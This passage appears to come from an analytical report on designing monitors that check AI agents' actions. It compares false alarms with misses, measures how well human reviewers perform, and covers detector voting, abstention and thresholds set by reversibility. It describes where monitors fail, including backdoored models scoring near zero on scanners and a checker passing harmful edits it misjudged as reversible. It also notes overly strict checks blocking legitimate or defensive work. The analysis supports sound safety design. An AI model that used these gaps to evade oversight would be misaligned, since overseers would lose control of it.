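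2Δ*T*/*T* = [(1 + κ)Δ*T* + κΔ*F*]/[(1 + κ)*T* + κ*F*].

Solving for the number of extra false alarms per extra correct flag gives

Δ*F*/Δ*T* = 1 + 1/κ + 2*F*/*T*.

Lowering the threshold beyond this point reduces the number caught. With κ at 0.4%, the limit is 251 plus twice the current average number of false alarms per correct flag. That average is 86 at the peak in the table, so the limit there is about 423.

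Reviewers of permission prompts may do much worse than this. Late in their sessions, Anthropic's testers refused only 5% of dangerous commands, even though about one prompt in 50 was dangerous. To match that result, κ must be about 40%, or 100 times the value from visual search. The best threshold would then flag only about 14 of the 100 harmful actions, and reviewers would catch five or six. Some of the testers' misses probably had other causes, so this estimate may be too pessimistic.

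The peak doesn't depend on this exact formula, but it does require reviewers' performance to fall fast enough as false alarms increase. Raising the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.5% increases the number of harmful actions flagged from 78 to 90. Reviewers will still catch fewer harmful actions overall if the share of flagged ones they recognise falls by more than about 13.5% of its previous value. If false alarms affected reviewers as little as they affected the controllers in the study by Wickens and colleagues, reviewers would always catch more with the more sensitive detector.

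A developer therefore has to test reviewers at the same precision they face in real work. In the model, the reviewers in the last row recognise 4% of correct flags, but they would recognise 99% in a test where half of the cases were harmful.

Planting known harmful cases among the flags would give a realistic measure of how many reviewers catch, and could also keep them alert. With 5,000 planted cases among the 500,000 daily flags in the last row, about 1% of the flags would be harmful cases. Under the model, reviewers would catch about 64 of the 90 real cases instead of 4, provided they couldn't tell the planted cases from real ones.

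## Alternatives to one-sided error: voting, abstention and graded responses

Some designers tune a verifier to tolerate more false alarms and others to tolerate more misses, and both have good reasons. A designer can also avoid choosing one direction for every case by having several detectors vote, adding an "uncertain" verdict, or setting different thresholds for different kinds of action.

### Reasons to err towards flags

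Anthropic's command checker blocks doubtful deletions partly because they may be impossible to undo. The cost rule supports this, since permanent damage makes a miss more harmful. But a wrongful block can do permanent damage too. If an agent is cancelling a stolen password while a thief is using it, blocking the agent gives the thief more time. The argument also applies only to irreversible actions, so it doesn't justify a strict check on edits that a user can undo with one command.

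An unknown base rate is another reason for caution. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reliability Study* (2002) describes how the industry once underestimated a rare danger. In 1969, experts estimated that accidents in which a reactor failed to shut down when needed would happen less than once in a million years, so plant designs did not have to allow for them. An advisory committee warned that several parts might fail together and make such accidents more likely. In 1980, 76 of the 185 control rods at one reactor failed to go in fully, and in 1983 the shutdown breakers at another failed to open. The commission later required backup systems.

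Under the cost rule, a developer who is unsure of the base rate should use the average of the possible rates. If harm is equally likely to affect one action in 1,000 or one in a million, the average is about one in 2,000. The higher estimate accounts for almost all of that average, so this kind of uncertainty favours flagging. If an audit then ruled out the higher estimate, the developer could require evidence about 500 times as strong before flagging.

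Anthropic also defends extra flags, such as those from the "safety margin" in Fable 5's classifiers, as protection against adversaries. A margin works against attacks that lower a detector's score only a little. It wouldn't have helped with the five backdoored models that Microsoft's scanner missed, because their scores were close to zero.

### Reasons to err towards misses

Makers of bug-finding software have long faced the same choice. A static analyser examines a program's code without running it. Researchers call an analyser sound if it reports every possible bug of a certain kind, such as every division by zero. To avoid missing any, it has to flag every line that it can't prove safe.

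Suppose a program divides by *y* × *y* + 1, where *y* is a whole number from −10 to 10. The divisor is always at least 1. A simple analyser that tracks only the range of each value multiplies that range by itself and gets −100 to 100, because it ignores that both factors are the same number. Adding 1 gives −99 to 101, which includes zero, so the analyser raises a false alarm. A more precise analyser would avoid this mistake, but *Static Analysis in Industry*, a university lecture, states that no analysis can avoid both false alarms and missed errors. A perfect analyser could also determine whether any program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

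Coverity, a company that began selling a bug-finder in 2002, deliberately gave up soundness. Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010), in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, explain that the tool could skip code that caused many false alarms, sometimes whole files. In their experience, once more than 30% of reports are false, users easily start to ignore the tool or dismiss real bugs that they don't understand, which lowers their trust further. Coverity aimed for less than 20% in its established checks, and usually chose to raise fewer false alarms over finding more bugs. For years it even left out checks for bugs that occur when parts of a program run at the same time, because many users couldn't follow the explanations, although the bugs were not too hard to find.

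Google's limits depend on how much a report disrupts a programmer's work. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues (2015), in *Tricorder*, describe the company's platform for running such tools:

| Where the report appears | What a false report does | Share of false reports that Google tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| When the code compiles | Stops the build | Essentially zero |
| When a colleague reviews the code | Adds a comment to read | Under 10% |
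| In nightly results for a clean-up team | Adds to the team's sorting | Higher, with no stated limit |

Google counts a report as false if the programmer chooses not to act on it, even if it is technically correct. To estimate the share of false reports, its platform compares clicks on "not useful" with clicks that request or apply a fix. A tool goes on probation when "not useful" reaches 10% of these clicks, and Google may switch it off above 25%. The estimate is rough, since the platform produced about 93,000 reports a day but received only about 760 clicks on "not useful" or "please fix", partly because it hid most reports by default.

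These limits are all shares of reports, so they correspond to a precision of 80–90%, not a false-alarm rate. Bug-finders can reach this precision because bugs are common. In the earlier example, where one agent action in a million is harmful, a monitor with a 10% miss rate would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 4.4 million to reach 80% precision.

Coverity's and Google's experience shows what keeps programmers using a tool, but not that misses do little harm. Bessey and colleagues point out that customers usually can't see misses, so a seller hears much more about false alarms. Google mostly ships server software, which it can easily fix after release. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018), in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, say one of them chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily". They add that developers of aircraft and medical devices may use additional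 tools.

The argument about lost trust also depends on a person reading each report. In auto mode the agent receives the verdict, so no reviewer learns to ignore reports after seeing false alarms. Users could still switch auto mode off if false alarms are frequent.

False alarms can also block defensive work, as Katie Moussouris warned in the dispute over Fable 5. But this is a reason to verify defenders and give them wider access, which reduces this harm without letting more attackers through.

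### Two votes out of three

Changing a threshold can't reduce both errors at once, but adding detectors can, provided that they make different mistakes. Suppose three detectors each have a false-alarm rate *p* and a miss rate *q*, their errors are independent, and the system flags a case when at least two of them do. A false alarm then requires two or three detectors to be wrong about the same harmless case. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and all three with probability *p*³, so

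false-alarm rate = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

A miss requires two or three detectors to pass the same harmful case, which gives

miss rate = 3*q*² − 2*q*³.

If one flag is enough, the system misses only what all three detectors miss, so the miss rate falls to *q*³. The false-alarm rate rises to 1 − (1 − *p*)³, which is almost 3*p* when *p* is small. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a 10% miss rate for each detector, the rules compare as follows:

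| The system flags if | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| A single detector flags | 5% | 10% |
| Any of three flags | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| Two of three flag | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three flag | 0.01% | 27.1% |
| Two of four flag | 1.4% | 0.4% |

A two-of-three vote reduces an error rate only if the rate is below 50%. On the deliberately unclear requests described earlier, Claude Code's checker passed 70% of the harmful actions it judged. Three independent checkers with that miss rate would pass 78% of such actions by majority vote.

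### How nuclear reactors vote

A needless reactor shutdown interrupts the power supply, while a failed shutdown can damage the core. In reactors made by Combustion Engineering, four separate channels measure conditions such as pressure and temperature and compare them with set limits. The reactor shuts down if any two channels measure values beyond the same limit. The NRC lists nine kinds of shutdown signal for these reactors, all of which use this two-out-of-four rule. The system has six logic units, one for each pair of channels, and any of them can start the shutdown.

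One faulty channel therefore can't shut the reactor down, and two dead ones can't prevent a shutdown. When staff test a channel they bypass it, which leaves a two-of-three vote among the others. With independent errors, the four-channel system has

false-alarm rate = 6*p*² − 8*p*³ + 3*p*⁴

miss rate = 4*q*³ − 3*q*⁴.

The rule can also vary with the reactor's state. The *Westinghouse RPS System Description*, which covers another manufacturer's reactors, lists a one-of-two rule for two signals that guard against sudden power increases when the reactor is at low power. Most signals that matter at higher power need two votes out of four, probably because a needless shutdown costs little when the reactor is producing little or no electricity.

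### When detectors share their mistakes

The formulas overstate the benefit of voting because real detectors often fail together. NRC estimates that Combustion Engineering's automatic shutdown systems would fail about seven times in a million demands. Around 99% of that risk comes from several similar parts failing for the same reason, such as wear in the relays. NRC based the estimate on failure rates for individual parts because no complete system failed between 1984 and 1998. The backup systems that the commission required use different measurements and equipment, so one cause is less likely to disable both the main system and its backup. In separate guidance on digital controls, NRC warns that a shared fault can also trigger a safety system when nothing is wrong.

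Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of harmful cases. Half of each detector's misses are cases that all three miss, and the rest are independent. Requiring two of the three to flag a case lowers the miss rate to about 5.8%, compared with 2.8% if all misses were independent. Flagging a case when any detector flags it lowers the rate to about 5%, compared with 0.1%. No voting rule can go below 5% without flagging cases that all three detectors pass.

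Detectors vary in how much their findings overlap. Bessey and colleagues call it an "open secret" that even a much better bug-finder rarely finds all the bugs that a worse one finds. Backdoor scanners seem to overlap more. In the first nine rounds of the TrojAI competition, the average correlation between two scanners' outputs ranged from 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the round and the set of models.

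Reese and colleagues report two attempts to combine these scanners. In one, the evaluators used each scanner's estimated probability that a model had a backdoor to train two weighted votes, a linear one and a more flexible support vector machine. On the models used for training, one of the two votes beat every individual scanner in all nine rounds. On new models, that happened in only five rounds.

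In the other attempt, the evaluators used a random forest, which averages many small decision trees. They trained each tree on a different random sample of models and limited each step to a random selection of scanners. The table shows the average penalty on new models in three of the rounds. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would give 0.69.

| Method | Round 3 | Round 6 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
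| Best single scanner | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Linear vote | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Support vector machine | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Random forest | 0.15 | 0.20 | Not tested |

The evaluators think the weighted votes overfitted their training models and similar scanners may have reinforced each other's mistakes. In round 8, the support vector machine did slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The random forest beat the best single scanner in both rounds where the evaluators tried it, but two rounds are limited evidence.

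Combining scanners from different teams mattered more than combining many scanners. In round 3, a forest using all 17 eligible scanners scored 0.148 (lower is better), and one using five scanners from three teams scored 0.149. The best forest limited to one team's scanners scored 0.233. But scanners from different teams can still make the same mistakes, and a majority vote would have flagged the clean TrojAI models that most teams misjudged.

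### The verdict "uncertain"

A verifier can also abstain. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for when to do so. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a version for two classes, with a loss of 1 for either error and a loss of *c* for abstaining. A verifier using this rule would flag a case if the probability of harm is above 1 − *c*, pass it if the probability is below *c*, and abstain in between. With *c* = 0.2, it would abstain unless the probability of harm is above 80% or below 20%. If *c* is more than 0.5, it should never abstain, because guessing at random has an expected loss of only 0.5.

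The same reasoning works when misses and false alarms have different costs. For an action that is harmful with probability *p*, the expected costs are

- *p* × C_miss for passing it
- (1 − *p*) × C_fa for blocking it
- C_ask for sending it to a reviewer who always decides correctly.

The verifier should choose whichever has the lowest expected cost: passing an action, blocking it or sending it to a reviewer. If a miss costs $10,000, a false alarm $20 and a review $2, the verifier should pass actions with a probability of harm below 0.02%, block those above 90% and send the rest to the reviewer. Without a reviewer, it should block everything above 0.2%. The reviewer prevents false alarms on actions between 0.2% and 90%, and prevents misses on those between 0.02% and 0.2%.

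If a review costs more than a false alarm, blocking is cheaper than asking for a review, whatever the probability of harm. This often applies to coding agents, which can usually retry a blocked command for a few cents.

A poor reviewer can also remove the benefit of asking. If an action has a 1% probability of harm, blocking it costs $19.80 on average and asking a perfect reviewer costs $2. The testers in Anthropic's study caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Even if a reviewer with that catch rate never refused a harmless command, asking them would cost an average of $2 plus 1% × 86.4% × $10,000, or $88.40, which is much more than blocking.

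If nobody resolves an uncertain case, the system must still handle it somehow, so the verdict has the same effect as a pass or a flag. Tanveer's scanner labeled every clean model "suspicious", which would have left the whole decision to a reviewer. The reviewer can be another AI model, as in two-stage screening.

Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the probability estimates contain errors, the rule is no longer optimal and separate thresholds for each class can do better. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes declining because a case is ambiguous from declining because it is new. A detector may give a new case a confident but wrong probability, and then Chow's rule won't send it to a reviewer. Adding a separate novelty test would bring back the false-alarm problem of anomaly detectors.

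### Thresholds set by reversibility

A single threshold applies the same standard to deleting a backup and renaming a file, although missing a harmful deletion costs far more. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million actions a day, of which 100,000 are irreversible. One in 1,000 actions is harmful among both the reversible and the irreversible ones. Each false alarm costs $1, and missing a harmful action costs $10 if it is reversible and $10,000 if it is not. The checker's scores follow the bell-curve model, with the averages for harmful and harmless actions three standard deviations apart.

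If the company uses one threshold based on the average cost of a miss, $1,009, the checker should flag actions with a probability of harm above about 0.1%. With separate thresholds, it should flag reversible actions only above 9.1% and irreversible ones above 0.01%.

| Per day | One threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on reversible actions | 60,500 | 1,100 |
| False alarms on irreversible actions | 6,700 | 23,200 |
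| Misses on reversible actions | 60 | 462 |
| Misses on irreversible actions | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| Total cost | $134,000 | $41,000 |

The two thresholds cut the total cost by about 70% with the same detector. The company has fewer false alarms overall and fewer irreversible misses, but about 400 more reversible misses a day, which cost about $4,000.

The saving depends on sorting actions correctly. If the checker treated 5% of the irreversible actions as reversible, the total would rise to about $65,000. At about 20%, two thresholds would cost as much as one. Auto mode made this kind of mistake in the test by Ji and colleagues, where it treated harmful edits to project files as reversible and let them through unchecked.

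A developer can also make more actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days. If that worked for half of the irreversible actions in this example, the total would fall from $41,000 to about $23,000 a day, plus the cost of storage.
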